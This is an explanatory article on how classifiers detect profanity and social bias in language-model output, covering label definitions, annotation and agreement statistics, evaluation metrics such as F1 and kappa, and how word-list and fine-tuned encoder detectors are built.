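# Automated detection of profanity and biased language in model-generated text: labels, metrics and their limits

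## What the detectors look for and how their answers are counted

Detectors of profanity and biased language are text classifiers, programs that take in a text and return a score or a label for one or more categories, such as swearing or prejudice against a religion. Website operators use them to moderate what people post. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, also run detectors on the text their models learn from and the text their models write.

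Profanity detectors and bias detectors look for different things, as two invented chatbot replies show. When a user finally fixes a program, the chatbot says, "That was one hell of a stubborn bug, but the damn thing works now." When an employer asks for hiring advice, it says, "Older applicants are wonderfully loyal, though for a job with new software you will be happier with someone young." A profanity detector should flag only the first reply, which swears but hurts nobody, and a bias detector should flag only the second, which advises the employer, without a rude word, to pass people over because of their age. A single "bad language" score for both cannot show which problem a model has.

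### Four labels that overlap

Profanity is swearing and obscene or insulting wording, whatever its target or intent. Definitions of even this fairly concrete label differ on whether it includes insults. Google Cloud's *Moderate text*, the documentation of a commercial moderation service, defines profanity as "obscene or vulgar language such as cursing" and puts insults in a separate category. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), which describes IBM's detectors, defines profanity as offensive language or insults. "You are an idiot" is therefore profanity under IBM's definition but not necessarily under Google's, which counts it as an insult.

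Social bias is prejudice or stereotyping based on a group people belong to, with or without rude words. Padhi and colleagues illustrate it with a reply much like the hiring advice above. Asked what makes a good leader, the model answers in the tone of a management handbook that one (made-up) people has historically seemed more resilient under pressure, while another is nurturing and better suited to supportive roles.

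In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023) define social bias far more broadly, as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups that arise from historical imbalances of power. Their definition includes a model that ranks job applications unfairly, even if nothing it writes contains biased wording. A detector that reads one text at a time cannot detect that unfairness. It can only catch social bias that shows in the wording, chiefly stereotypes and derogatory language.

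Toxicity is the umbrella label for text that is rude, disrespectful or abusive. The common wording comes from the Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as one "likely to make someone leave a discussion". This definition depends on the comment's effect, not on any particular word or target, so "Nobody asked you, go away" qualifies without swearing or mentioning a group.

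Hate speech is narrower than toxicity because it needs a particular kind of target. *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* (Tillmann, Trivedi and Bhattacharjee, 2024) uses a definition from earlier work, under which the text must spread hatred, incite violence or threaten people's freedom, dignity or safety, and must target a protected group, or a person for belonging to one.

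Profanity and biased language can each occur without the other. Malmasi and Zampieri (2017), in *Detecting Hate Speech in Social Media*, point out that people swear for style or emphasis without targeting anyone, and that a writer can denigrate or threaten a group without any profanity. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, call the second case implicit hate speech, which works through stereotypes, sarcasm, irony or metaphor. They also describe the reverse case, in which members of a group reclaim a slur and use it among themselves.

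The exact boundaries are not settled. The hiring advice is plainly biased, but whether it is hate speech depends on the definition. Under the two-part definition it probably isn't, since it neither spreads hatred nor threatens anyone in an obvious way. Hartmann and colleagues define hate speech more broadly, as an act of discrimination through language that works to deny people equal opportunities, and one could argue that the advice fits that definition.

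Definitions also disagree about harmless swearing. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace*, count profanity as toxic, arguing that obscene wording damages a conversation by itself. A cheerful "damn" that drives nobody away is not toxic under Perspective's definition. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) lists definitions from several datasets that differ in the same way. OLID counts any post with a swear word as offensive, while another dataset's definition, written for chat in online games, requires a threat, an attack on another player or some other harm to the enjoyment of the game.

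These differences matter more because people often use the words interchangeably. Many early studies conflated hate speech and offensive language, according to *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017). *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) reports that researchers still apply the labels "toxic", "hateful", "offensive" and "abusive" to what is effectively the same data. A label's name is therefore weak evidence of what a detector responds to.

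### Where detectors meet language models

Developers use detectors to clean the text a model will learn from. Detectors also screen a model's replies before users read them and, in evaluations, measure how often a model writes something objectionable.

To clean data, Tillmann and colleagues score every sentence of a document and discard the document if too large a share of its sentences scores above a set threshold. *Apertus* (2025), which presents the multilingual model of that name, instead scores web documents in nine languages and removes the highest-scoring 5% in each. This rule removes the same share of documents however toxic the collection is. The "toxicity" classifiers were trained largely on a corpus with labels for four sorts of bias (race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, ability) and for violence and abuse, but no separate label for swearing.

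Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets. They found toxicity classifiers in the pipelines of Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, among others. Gemma also used word lists or similar rules, as did T5 and Falcon. The researchers then ran several filters on samples of the public web. A common list of banned words removed 4.2% of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3% of those that named Western men. A small classifier, profanity-check, removed 0.89% and 0.21%, a ratio of about four to one.

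Removing toxic text from training data can also leave the model with a poorer grasp of what toxicity is. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports experiments that mixed text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, into clean training data. Before any further intervention, models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxic output after training, those trained on more 4chan text became less toxic than the others, up to a point. This is a reason to label toxic text carefully rather than assume that removing more of it is always better.

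Screening is the most familiar use of these detectors. Padhi and colleagues built theirs to run alongside any language model and check both the user's request and the model's reply in real time. A developer can also use a detector earlier, while the model is still generating text. Tillmann and colleagues give the example of a model completing a sentence about how Arabs always smell. The most likely ending was an obscenity, with a likelihood score of −1.08, while "roses" scored −1.41. They then added the detector's score for being free of hate, abuse and profanity, which was 0.16 for the obscenity and 0.86 for "roses". The totals were −0.92 and −0.55, which ranked "roses" first.

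They call the result pleasant and acceptable. The repair removed the profanity, but the result still generalises about how every member of an ethnic group smells.

To grade a model, an evaluator runs a detector on many of its outputs. Gallegos and colleagues distinguish measures that rely on a classifier from measures that compare each word with a prepared list. A word list would find the "damn" in the first invented reply and nothing in the second.

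### Four forms of answer

Detectors differ in the form of answer they can give, and each form needs its own scoring method. *KoMultiText* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2023), a Korean dataset of human comments, contains three of the four forms. It has 150,000 comments from a large online forum, and four annotators labelled more than 40,000 of them.

Their profanity label is binary: a comment either contains profanity (1) or does not (0).

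The bias labels use multi-label classification, so a text can have several labels or none. For example, a comment that sneers at the women of some religion could get two. Each of the nine types of bias gets its own yes or no, which allows 512 combinations.

The third form is an ordinal label, a step on an ordered scale. Choi and colleagues' "preference" label runs from 0 (hate) to 4 (love) according to how favourable the writer's attitude is. "Hate" here means strong dislike, not hate speech, so a civil explanation of why the writer loathes a film belongs at or near 0. The order matters because mistaking love for like is a smaller error than mistaking love for hate, but the steps are not necessarily equal in size.

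The remaining form assigns each text to exactly one of several classes. In the data that Malmasi and Zampieri used, annotators sorted 14,509 English tweets into hate speech (2,399), offensive language without hate speech (4,836) and neither (7,274). A hateful tweet full of swearing is labeled only as hate speech, so the labels can't be used to count profane tweets. The classes are also hard to separate. The most common error of Malmasi and Zampieri's classifier was confusing hate speech with other offensive language.

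### From a score to a flag

Most detectors first produce a score between 0 and 1. Tillmann and colleagues show this with four versions of one sentence. "Those people are very nice indeed" scores 0.0003. The version with "very bad" scores 0.3588, the one with "shamelessly bad" scores 0.6120, and the one with a swear word in front of "bad" scores 0.9836. Someone then has to pick a threshold, the score above which the detector flags the output. A threshold of 0.5 flags the last two versions, 0.3 flags the last three, and 0.9 flags only the one with the swear word.

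Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, part of an online course, advises against the seemingly natural threshold of 0.5 when one kind of mistake is worse than the other or when the category is rare.

Google Cloud warns that its scores express how likely a text is to belong to a category, not how severe it is, so a mild but obvious case can score higher than a grave but unusual one. The same seems true of the IBM detector, because its task is to label each sentence yes or no, and such labels don't record degrees of severity. Tillmann and colleagues nevertheless describe higher-scoring content as "more" hateful, abusive or profane.

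### Counting right and wrong answers

Once the threshold is fixed, each text falls into one of the four cells of a table called a confusion matrix, depending on whether the detector flagged it and whether it should have been flagged, which in practice human annotators decide. Suppose a test set has 1,000 texts, of which 200 are profane. The detector flags 190 of the profane texts, misses the other 10, and wrongly flags 10 of the clean ones.

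| | Truly profane | Not profane |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false positives, FP) |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 790 (true negatives, TN) |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that truly belong to the category:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{190}{200} = 0.95$$

Recall is the share of texts in the category that the detector flags:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{190}{200} = 0.95$$

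F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{380}{400} = 0.95$$

Precision, recall and F1 are equal here only because there are as many misses as false alarms. If the operator raises the threshold and the detector then finds 150 profane texts with 2 false alarms, precision rises to 0.99, recall drops to 0.75, and F1 is 0.85.

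F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall because it is low when either one is low. A detector that flags only ten texts, all correctly, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05. The ordinary average of those is 0.53, while F1 is 0.10.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but an operator may care more about one than the other. Hartmann and colleagues describe false positives as over-moderation, which silences legitimate speech, and false negatives as under-moderation, which leaves people exposed to hate speech. A children's homework helper would need a different balance between these errors than a tool for historians who study racist pamphlets.

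### Why accuracy misleads for rare categories

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. In the example above it is (190 + 790) / 1,000, or 0.98. This makes the detector look better than the other figures do, because the correct decisions include the 790 clean texts, most of which were presumably easy to classify.

The effect gets worse as the category gets rarer. Google gives the extreme case: if a category is present in 1% of texts, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Among 1,000 texts it is right about the 990 that lack the category and wrong about the 10 that have it. Its recall is 0 and so is its F1. (Its precision is undefined, since it has flagged nothing.)

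A more useful detector finds 8 of the 10 and raises 12 false alarms, so its recall is 0.80, its precision 0.40 and its F1 0.53. Yet its accuracy is (8 + 978) / 1,000, or 98.6%, which is lower than the useless detector's.

An accuracy figure needs a baseline for comparison, which is the score for always giving the most common answer. Malmasi and Zampieri's best classifier sorted tweets into three classes with 78.0% accuracy, about 28 points above the 50.1% baseline for always answering "neither". For a type of bias that appears in one text in a hundred, the baseline is 99%, so even a perfect detector could raise accuracy by only one point. Precision and recall for that category still measure how well a detector finds the bias, provided researchers report them separately rather than averaging them over all categories.

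## How the labels are defined and assigned

Precision and recall are only as reliable as the labels used to calculate them. Before annotators (the people who read and label the texts) can start, someone has to choose how much text gets one label, list the categories, and decide whether labels can overlap, whether they record severity, and how to label unusual cases. Annotators often disagree when they apply these rules.

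IBM's Granite Guardian detector is a good main example because its annotators labelled replies from language models, not social media posts. Padhi and colleagues took opening messages from Anthropic's harmlessness dataset and had three language models answer them. They sent 7,000 pairs of message and reply to a data-labelling company, where three people labelled each pair independently. The team later added 1,000 pairs on which an early version of the detector was least certain, and about 2,000 pairs written entirely by language models.

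### Words, sentences or whole replies

Labeling small units of text shows exactly where a problem is. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), a study of slanted wording in the news, marked individual biased words in short statements. But small units lose context. Suppose a model writes, "Some people say women can't drive. That is a myth." An annotator who labels each sentence separately would probably mark the first as biased, while one who labels the whole reply would not.

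*When in Doubt, Cascade* (Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between using a stereotype and mentioning it. An early IBM bias detector raised many of its false alarms on replies in which Meta's Llama 2 model repeated a prejudiced statement to reject it. The researchers therefore count mentions as unbiased.

Sahoo, Gupta and Bhattacharyya (2022), in *Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets*, treat quotations differently in ToxicBias, their dataset of 5,409 online comments. They label a comment as biased even if it only quotes a politician's attack on Mexicans, because they think repeating the attack does just as much harm. The two rules don't flatly contradict each other, since quoting a claim without comment is different from rebutting it, but a detector trained on both datasets would see inconsistent labels for repeated stereotypes.

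Even a whole reply may be impossible to label correctly without the message it answers. "Yes, absolutely" is harmless as an answer to "Is it raining?" but prejudiced as an answer to "Are immigrants lazier than other people?" Padhi and colleagues had annotators label the message and the reply separately, and their detector takes the user's message as input along with the reply it classifies. The ToxicBias annotators saw each comment without its conversation. When one commenter asked whether something was "the white kind", the annotators could not tell whether this meant a colour or a race, and the rule was to label such comments neutral.

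Some bias lies in what the writer leaves out, which an annotator can notice only by knowing the rest of the story. Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues (2026), in *MABPD*, looked at 100 biased news texts that their detector had missed, and in 46 of them the bias was of this kind.

### Kinds of language or groups of people

Padhi and colleagues' annotators used eight categories: bias, jailbreaking (manipulating a model into misbehaving), violence, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour, AI refusal and other. Their guidelines define bias as "Prejudice against a group based on identity or characteristics", with the example of someone who does not want to hire an "orange" person. They define profanity as "Use of offensive language, insults, or curse words". Annotators also labelled each text as safe or unsafe overall.

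These labels put all social bias in a single category, so they cannot show whether a model is worse about age than about religion. A designer who wants more detail can divide bias by the kind of language or by the group it targets. Sahoo and colleagues give the example "All Asian people are bad drivers". It shares a category with "All teenagers are selfish" if the labels are based on kinds of language, because both are generalisations, but with an anti-Asian slur if they are based on groups.

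Categories based on the type of language help a developer see why a detector fails. A detector that catches slurs but misses generalisations needs more examples of generalisations, whichever group they concern. But these categories can't show whether the detector protects Muslims less well than Christians. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses nine group-based categories, partly because anti-discrimination law is also organised by group.

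Group-based categories each mix crude and polite prejudice. If most of the examples under "race" contain slurs, a detector can score well on race while missing nearly every politely worded stereotype.

Category labels leave out any group that the designer did not list. ToxicBias has five categories (gender, religion, race, LGBTQ and politics) because Sahoo and colleagues found too few examples of other kinds in their source data. Advice not to hire older applicants fits none of these categories, and neither does an example from Nagireddy and colleagues in which someone refuses to hire a babysitter with facial scars.

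ToxicBias records the category, the target group and a short statement of the implied belief, such as "muslims are violent". This takes annotators more time, but it lets researchers sort the same comments by group or by belief.

### Where nation and race overlap

Datasets can put bias against the same group in different categories. When Majumdar and colleagues combined twelve datasets, they found bias against Arabs under race in one and under religion in another, and moved it all to race. They put bias against Chinese or Mexican people under nationality, and labeled bias against Jewish people as both race and religion. ToxicBias has no category for nationality, and its list of targets under race includes Canadians.

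Any rule for choosing between overlapping labels is partly arbitrary, and the choice affects the scores. Most readers would call a text that mocks Chinese people's eyes racially biased, but a rule based on the group's name would label it as nationality bias. If a detector labels the text as racial bias, that one reasonable label counts as two errors, a false positive for race and a false negative for nationality. Allowing both labels avoids the problem only if annotators apply both consistently.

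### What insults do to the border with bias

Padhi and colleagues define profanity more than once, and the definitions put the border with bias in different places. The annotators' version includes insults. A longer version, written for the detector's instructions, covers mainly swear words and crude expressions and excludes slurs against particular groups. Some invented texts show the difference:

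| Text | Annotators' definitions | Detector's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| "This damn printer!" | profanity | profanity |
| "You are an idiot." | profanity | doubtful |
| "People from that country are idiots." | profanity and bias | bias, perhaps profanity |
| A slur for an ethnic group | profanity and bias | bias |
| "People from that country do best in simple jobs." | bias | bias |

The annotators' "profane" category includes insults, so a count of profane replies combines those that swear at a printer with those that abuse the user. Including insults also makes the profanity and bias labels occur together more often, because every insult to a group gets both. A detector could then learn to treat rude wording as a sign of bias, catching the third and fourth texts but missing the last one.

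The slur is the most awkward case because annotators who followed their guidelines would have labelled it as profanity, but the detector's definition excludes it. Some training examples therefore contradict the definition that accompanies them, unless the team removed such cases when it converted the labels.

Later versions of Granite Guardian have kept bias and profanity as separate categories. IBM's documentation for version 3.3 still counts insults as profanity. It adds "harm engagement", for a reply that goes along with a harmful request, and "evasiveness", for one that avoids the request without good reason. An annotator needs the user's message to judge either. Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*, a page for the version released in April 2026, lists the built-in harm categories as general harm, social bias, jailbreaking, violence, profanity, sexual content and unethical behaviour. Developers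 can also write their own criteria. A company could define age bias separately, for example, but it would then have to test how well the detector handles the new definition.

### Several labels, severity and leftovers

Annotators for Granite Guardian could list several category numbers for one text, which avoids the undercount caused by allowing only one category per text. About 12% of the ToxicBias comments belong to more than one bias category, including an insult to "liberal women" that counts as both political and gender bias. Majumdar and colleagues found a similar share among the biased texts in their collection.

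Like other yes-or-no labels, the Granite Guardian categories do not record severity, so a mild generalisation about a nation and a call to expel its people get the same bias label. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* grades statements by the share of their words that annotators marked as biased, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". Up to 10% is low bias, 10% to 30% is medium, and anything above that is high. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it measures the density of biased wording rather than its harm, so a statement with one vicious slur among 40 counted words (2.5%) is graded low. Annotators could instead rate severity directly, but that adds another judgement on which they can disagree.

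Padhi and colleagues use an "other" category for content that fits nowhere else, and give the example of a question about the weather in New York. But annotators could also use common sense to label a text unsafe when it fitted none of the six harm categories. Dangerous medical advice might therefore end up in "other" with the weather question, and only the overall safety label would distinguish the two.

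In a dataset about bias, "other" usually means prejudice against a group that isn't on the list. The category keeps those texts from being counted as harmless, but it is hard for a classifier to learn because, for example, prejudice against people with scars shares little wording with prejudice against people from a particular village. A score for "other" also doesn't measure how well the detector works for any one group, and the category's contents change whenever the designer adds a category to the list.

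Majumdar and colleagues label a text as unbiased if it targets none of their nine kinds of group. Political groups are not among the nine, so an attack on liberals is unbiased in their scheme but biased in ToxicBias. A detector that flags the attack as biased would therefore be correct by ToxicBias's labels and wrong by theirs.

According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotators normally do not record which guideline led them to a label. If they did, a designer could search the leftover cases for ones labelled for the same reason and give those their own category.

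### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of texts to which two annotators give the same label. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, warns that this can overstate reliability, especially when some labels are much more common than others. Suppose two annotators each mark 50 of 1,000 replies as profane. Even if they chose at random, they would agree on about 905 replies, almost all of them clean. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

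$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If the annotators both mark the same 30 replies and each marks 20 that the other does not, they agree on 960 of 1,000, or 96%, but kappa is only (0.960 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.58.

Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with missing labels and ordered scales. When two annotators assign yes-or-no labels and none are missing, it is equivalent to Cohen's kappa.

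Padhi and colleagues report these agreement figures:

| Category | Users' messages | Model replies |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.873 | 0.870 |
| Profanity | 0.817 | 0.842 |
| Violence | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| Sexual content | 0.890 | 0.822 |
| Unethical behaviour | 0.894 | 0.883 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.725 | 0.670 |
| AI refusal | – | 0.689 |
| Other | 0.892 | 0.811 |

The agreement statistic is not named. If the figures are kappas or alphas, the annotators agreed very well. If they are raw agreement rates, the 0.842 for profanity could be no better than chance, because two people who each marked a random 9% of replies as profane would agree on about 84% of all replies.

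There is weak evidence that the figures are not raw shares. If a typical pair of annotators disagreed about profanity on 15.8% of replies, they must have marked an average of at least 7.9% each as profane, because every disagreement involves one of them marking the reply. Yet an early version of the detector judged only 409 of 11,000 other replies (3.7%) to be unsafe in any way, though it may have missed many. On the other hand, 0.870 would be a remarkably high kappa for bias. Sahoo and colleagues' two annotators, who had detailed guidelines, reached 0.643 on the first 2,500 comments in ToxicBias.

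Agreement on replies is higher for bias than for profanity, which is also odd because swear words should be easy to spot. The reason may be that the profanity label includes insults, and it is harder to decide when rudeness becomes an insult than to recognise a swear word.

### Low agreement about media bias

Annotators have agreed much less in some research on media bias, meaning slant in the way news is worded. This is a related problem, but the slant need not concern a social group. In *Towards A Reliable Ground-Truth For Biased Language Detection*, Spinde, Krieger and colleagues (2021) paid participants on the website Prolific to label 100 news sentences. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.144, slightly above the 0.101 given in the paper for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Two annotators with a background in media bias and detailed instructions reached 0.419.

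The gap between 0.144 and 0.419 can't be attributed to expertise alone, because the two experts labelled 1,700 sentences while about a dozen Prolific participants labelled 100. *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (2022) offers a fairer comparison, with both groups judged on 1,700 sentences. Alpha was 0.21 for crowd workers and 0.39 for eight experts, which is still a large improvement but closer to a doubling than a tripling.

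Spinde and colleagues cite Krippendorff's textbook, which sets a minimum of 0.667 for alpha, his measure of agreement between annotators. They note that no available media-bias dataset comes near it. *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* calls an alpha of 0.40 "moderate". James notes that researchers have not settled on common thresholds, and that fixed ones may be too rigid for subjective tasks.

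Agreement in recent work is higher but still limited. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, three researchers reached an alpha of 0.47 when marking words, and the two most experienced reached 0.61. Joshi and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66 for three doctoral researchers who labelled 150 news texts.

Overall agreement can also be high when agreement on the category that matters is poor. For *Predicting Sentence-Level Factuality of News and Bias of Media Outlets* (2023), a linguist and a computer scientist sorted 6,191 news sentences into factual, biased and quotation. Their kappa over all three classes was 0.82. But they agreed on only 261 of the 579 sentences that at least one of them called biased, and their counts give a kappa of about 0.60 for biased sentences against the other two classes. Agreement on the easier classes, factual statements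 and quotations, raised the overall kappa.

### From three votes to one label

Most detectors learn from one label per text, so researchers have to combine the annotators' votes. Padhi and colleagues used two rules to do this. A text is unsafe under the strict rule if at least two of the three annotators call it unsafe, and under the relaxed rule if at least one does.

The rule for combining annotators' marks can greatly change how common a category appears to be. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are profane, and each of three annotators independently catches 80% of them and wrongly marks 3% of the clean ones. A relaxed rule, which labels a reply profane if any annotator marks it, finds nearly all of the 50 but also labels about 83 clean replies as profane, so most of its positive labels are wrong. A stricter rule, which requires at least two marks, finds about 45 of the 50 and mislabels only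 two or three clean replies. A detector trained on the relaxed labels would learn to flag too many clean replies.

Another option is to discuss the disputed texts. The linguist and the computer scientist did so in three meetings with two other judges. The linguist, an expert in media bias, had labeled 284 sentences biased that the computer scientist had labeled factual, and the judges mostly sided with the linguist. A majority of non-specialists might well have sided with the computer scientist. For ToxicBias, an expert settled disputes. Either method can correct an inattentive annotator, but it also gives the final judges a lot of influence over what the detector learns.

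Dataset makers can also leave a text unlabelled. *MBIC* (2021), which presents the crowd-labelled sentences that Spinde and colleagues reused, reports that 149 sentences got no label because the annotators disagreed too much. If a test set leaves out the texts that people find hard, a detector will perform better on it than in use.

The remaining option is to keep all the votes, which distinguishes a reply that all three annotators call profane from one that only two do. Suppose that out of 1,000 replies, 60 get three votes for profanity, 60 get two, 60 get one and the rest get none. A detector that always matches the majority flags the first 120 and has an F1 of 1.00. Measured against the individual votes, it has 300 hits, 60 false alarms and 60 misses, for an F1 of 0.83. No detector that gives one answer per reply could do much better, because the annotators disagree.

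### Disagreement with a pattern

Voting works well when annotators make unrelated mistakes, but many of their disagreements follow from who they are and what they believe. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies of posts that contained anti-Black language, African American English or vulgar words. Annotators who were more conservative, or whose answers to a questionnaire showed more racist beliefs, tended to see less toxicity than others did in anti-Black posts and more in posts written in African American English. If such annotators are in the majority, the winning label will reflect their view but look like a fact about the text.

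When annotators label news, their politics also matters. In *MBIC*, annotators agreed more with people who shared their ideology, and this was especially true of liberals. High agreement may therefore mean that a team has clear guidelines or that it hired similar people. Padhi and colleagues describe 18 annotators who varied in age, ethnicity and education but all lived in the United States.

Factors unrelated to annotators' opinions can affect their labels. In experiments on labelling hate speech, Jacob Beck found that annotators' answers varied with their first language and with whether two questions appeared on one screen or two. A person may also label the same text differently a month later, but *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that researchers rarely report whether each annotator's labels stay consistent over time.

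Whether disagreement between annotators is a fault depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, which records what different people believe, from prescriptive labelling, which applies one belief set out in guidelines. If a descriptive project asks whether people find a joke offensive, a split vote shows that their views differ. A split vote in a prescriptive project suggests that the guidelines are unclear or that somebody misapplied them. The paper advises dataset makers to choose one approach and state which.

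*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends the prescriptive approach for content moderation, where a company needs to apply one policy to everyone. A researcher who wants to know how many users a model's replies would offend needs descriptive labels instead. Padhi and colleagues' guidelines are mostly prescriptive, with defined categories and examples, but they also tell annotators to use common sense for anything else, which allows personal opinion to influence the labels.

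### When swearing is not a fault

A biased reply is usually a fault even if the user asked for it. Swearing is different because a user may want it and it may harm no one. A novelist may ask for an angry sailor's dialogue, a language learner may ask what a rude word means, and some people simply like a chatbot that swears. If a label records only whether a swear word is present, all of these replies get the same label as an unprovoked insult that contains one.

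Padhi and colleagues' definition for the detector partly allows for context, since it describes profanity as language that people consider offensive or unacceptable "in a given context". But they acknowledge that their detector does not fully account for context, such as a writer's intent or the social setting. One of their examples of a harmful message is a user's request for swear words to insult an "idiotic" neighbour. A company would understandably want to refuse this request, but surely because of the planned insult and not the vocabulary.

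Whether a comment is acceptable can also depend on who wrote it. Sahoo and colleagues discuss a comment containing a reclaimed racial slur. They would call the comment unbiased if the writer were African American and highly offensive otherwise. A language model has no ethnicity, so this exception doesn't clearly apply to its replies, except perhaps when it writes dialogue for a character.

Labels would be clearer if they recorded separately whether a reply contains profanity and whether the user asked for it or the setting allowed it. The first is a fairly stable fact about the text, while the second depends on the conversation and the operator's policy. With recent versions of Granite Guardian, an operator could write a criterion such as "the reply swears although the user did not ask for it". Annotators applying it would need to see the user's message and the operator's policy as well as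 the reply. With only the first label, a researcher can report how often a model swears, but not how often it swears when it shouldn't.

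## How the classifiers are built

A detector can look up words in a list, convert the whole text into numbers and classify those, tag the specific words that are profane or biased, or prompt a language model with a question about the text.

### Word lists

A word-list detector flags a text if it contains any entry on a list. The method is fast, needs no labelled examples and shows which word caused the flag. It suits profanity better than bias because there are fairly few swear words.

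The hard part is deciding what counts as a match. If the list contains "ass" and the program accepts that string anywhere, it flags "class" and "assess". If it accepts only whole words, it misses "badass" and "a$$". The developer can clean up the text before searching, but this causes new errors. Reducing repeated letters to one catches "damnnn", but if the program does the same to its list, "ass" becomes "as" and the program flags every use of that common word. Deleting spaces catches a swear word spelled out letter by letter, but it also finds one in "this hit song". Even an exact match can be inoffensive, such as "hell" in a religious text.

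Biased sentences often contain no word that would be on a word list. Powers, Raza and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in NLP*, give the example of a sentence that praises a female chief executive for a balance of work and family that some people found "surprising". Listing "female" and "surprising" would flag a lot of ordinary writing. Listing the names of groups would flag text that defends those groups as well as text that attacks them.

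### Fine-tuned encoders

Many detectors start from BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018, or from a successor such as RoBERTa. These networks are encoders, which turn text into vectors (lists of numbers). Developers fine-tune the encoder by training it further on labelled examples.

The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special marker in front. The network computes each token's vector from all the tokens in the text, so "hell" gets a different vector in a sermon than in an insult. The marker's vector serves as a summary of the whole text. An output layer multiplies the numbers in that vector by learned weights and adds the results to get a score for each category.

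In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) attached such a layer to BERT and three other encoders to detect hate speech. They set the maximum input length at 512 tokens, somewhat under 400 English words. A detector with this limit never processes a biased remark at the end of a long chatbot reply unless the developer splits the reply into parts.

What happens to the scores depends on the labels. If a text can have several labels at once, each score $z_c$ goes through a sigmoid function, which turns it into a probability between 0 and 1 regardless of the other scores:

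$$p_c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_c}}$$

If the classes exclude each other, a softmax function makes the probabilities add up to 1, so raising one lowers the rest:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A detector for all the labels in KoMultiText, the Korean dataset, would need one sigmoid for profanity, nine for the types of bias, and a softmax over five scores for the preference scale.

### The loss and the weight of a rare category

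During training, a program adjusts the network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The usual loss for labels that can occur together is binary cross-entropy, summed over the categories:

$$L = -\sum_c \left[\, w_c\, y_c \log p_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-p_c) \,\right]$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 if the text has label $c$ and 0 otherwise. The loss for a missed positive is $w_c$ times the loss for an equally confident false alarm. Developers raise $w_c$ above 1 for rare categories because otherwise the many negative examples dominate the total loss.

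Suppose 40 of 1,000 replies show age bias, and the network can distinguish three sorts of reply. Twenty have blatant wording, and 16 of these are biased. A hundred are ambiguous, and 20 of these are biased. The other 880 look harmless, but 4 are biased. With a weight of 1, the loss is lowest when each reply's score equals the share of biased replies in its group, so the blatant replies get 0.80 and the ambiguous ones 0.20. If a share $q$ of a group is biased, the best score under a weight $w$ is

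$$\frac{wq}{wq+1-q}$$

A weight of 5 therefore raises the ambiguous replies from 0.20 to 0.56, past a threshold of 0.5.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Biased replies flagged | 16 | 36 |
| False alarms | 4 | 84 |
| Biased replies missed | 24 | 4 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The detector finds 20 more biased replies but also raises 80 more false alarms. F1 drops from 0.53 to 0.45, though an operator who sends flagged replies to a human reviewer might gladly accept that trade-off.

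In this idealised case, the operator could have flagged the same replies by keeping the weight at 1 and lowering the threshold to just above 1/6. The weight also makes the scores unreliable as probabilities, since a reply scored at 0.56 has only a 20% chance of being biased. In real training the two methods are not quite interchangeable, because a higher weight can also change what the network learns from the few positive examples.

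### Why cross-entropy ignores order

For exclusive classes, the ordinary cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct class. The loss does not depend on how the network spreads the remaining probability. For a comment whose true rating is 4 (love) on KoMultiText's preference scale, a detector that gives 0.4 to rating 4 and 0.6 to rating 3 has a loss of 0.92. A detector that gives 0.4 to rating 4 and 0.6 to rating 0 (hate) has the same loss, although its most probable rating is hate.

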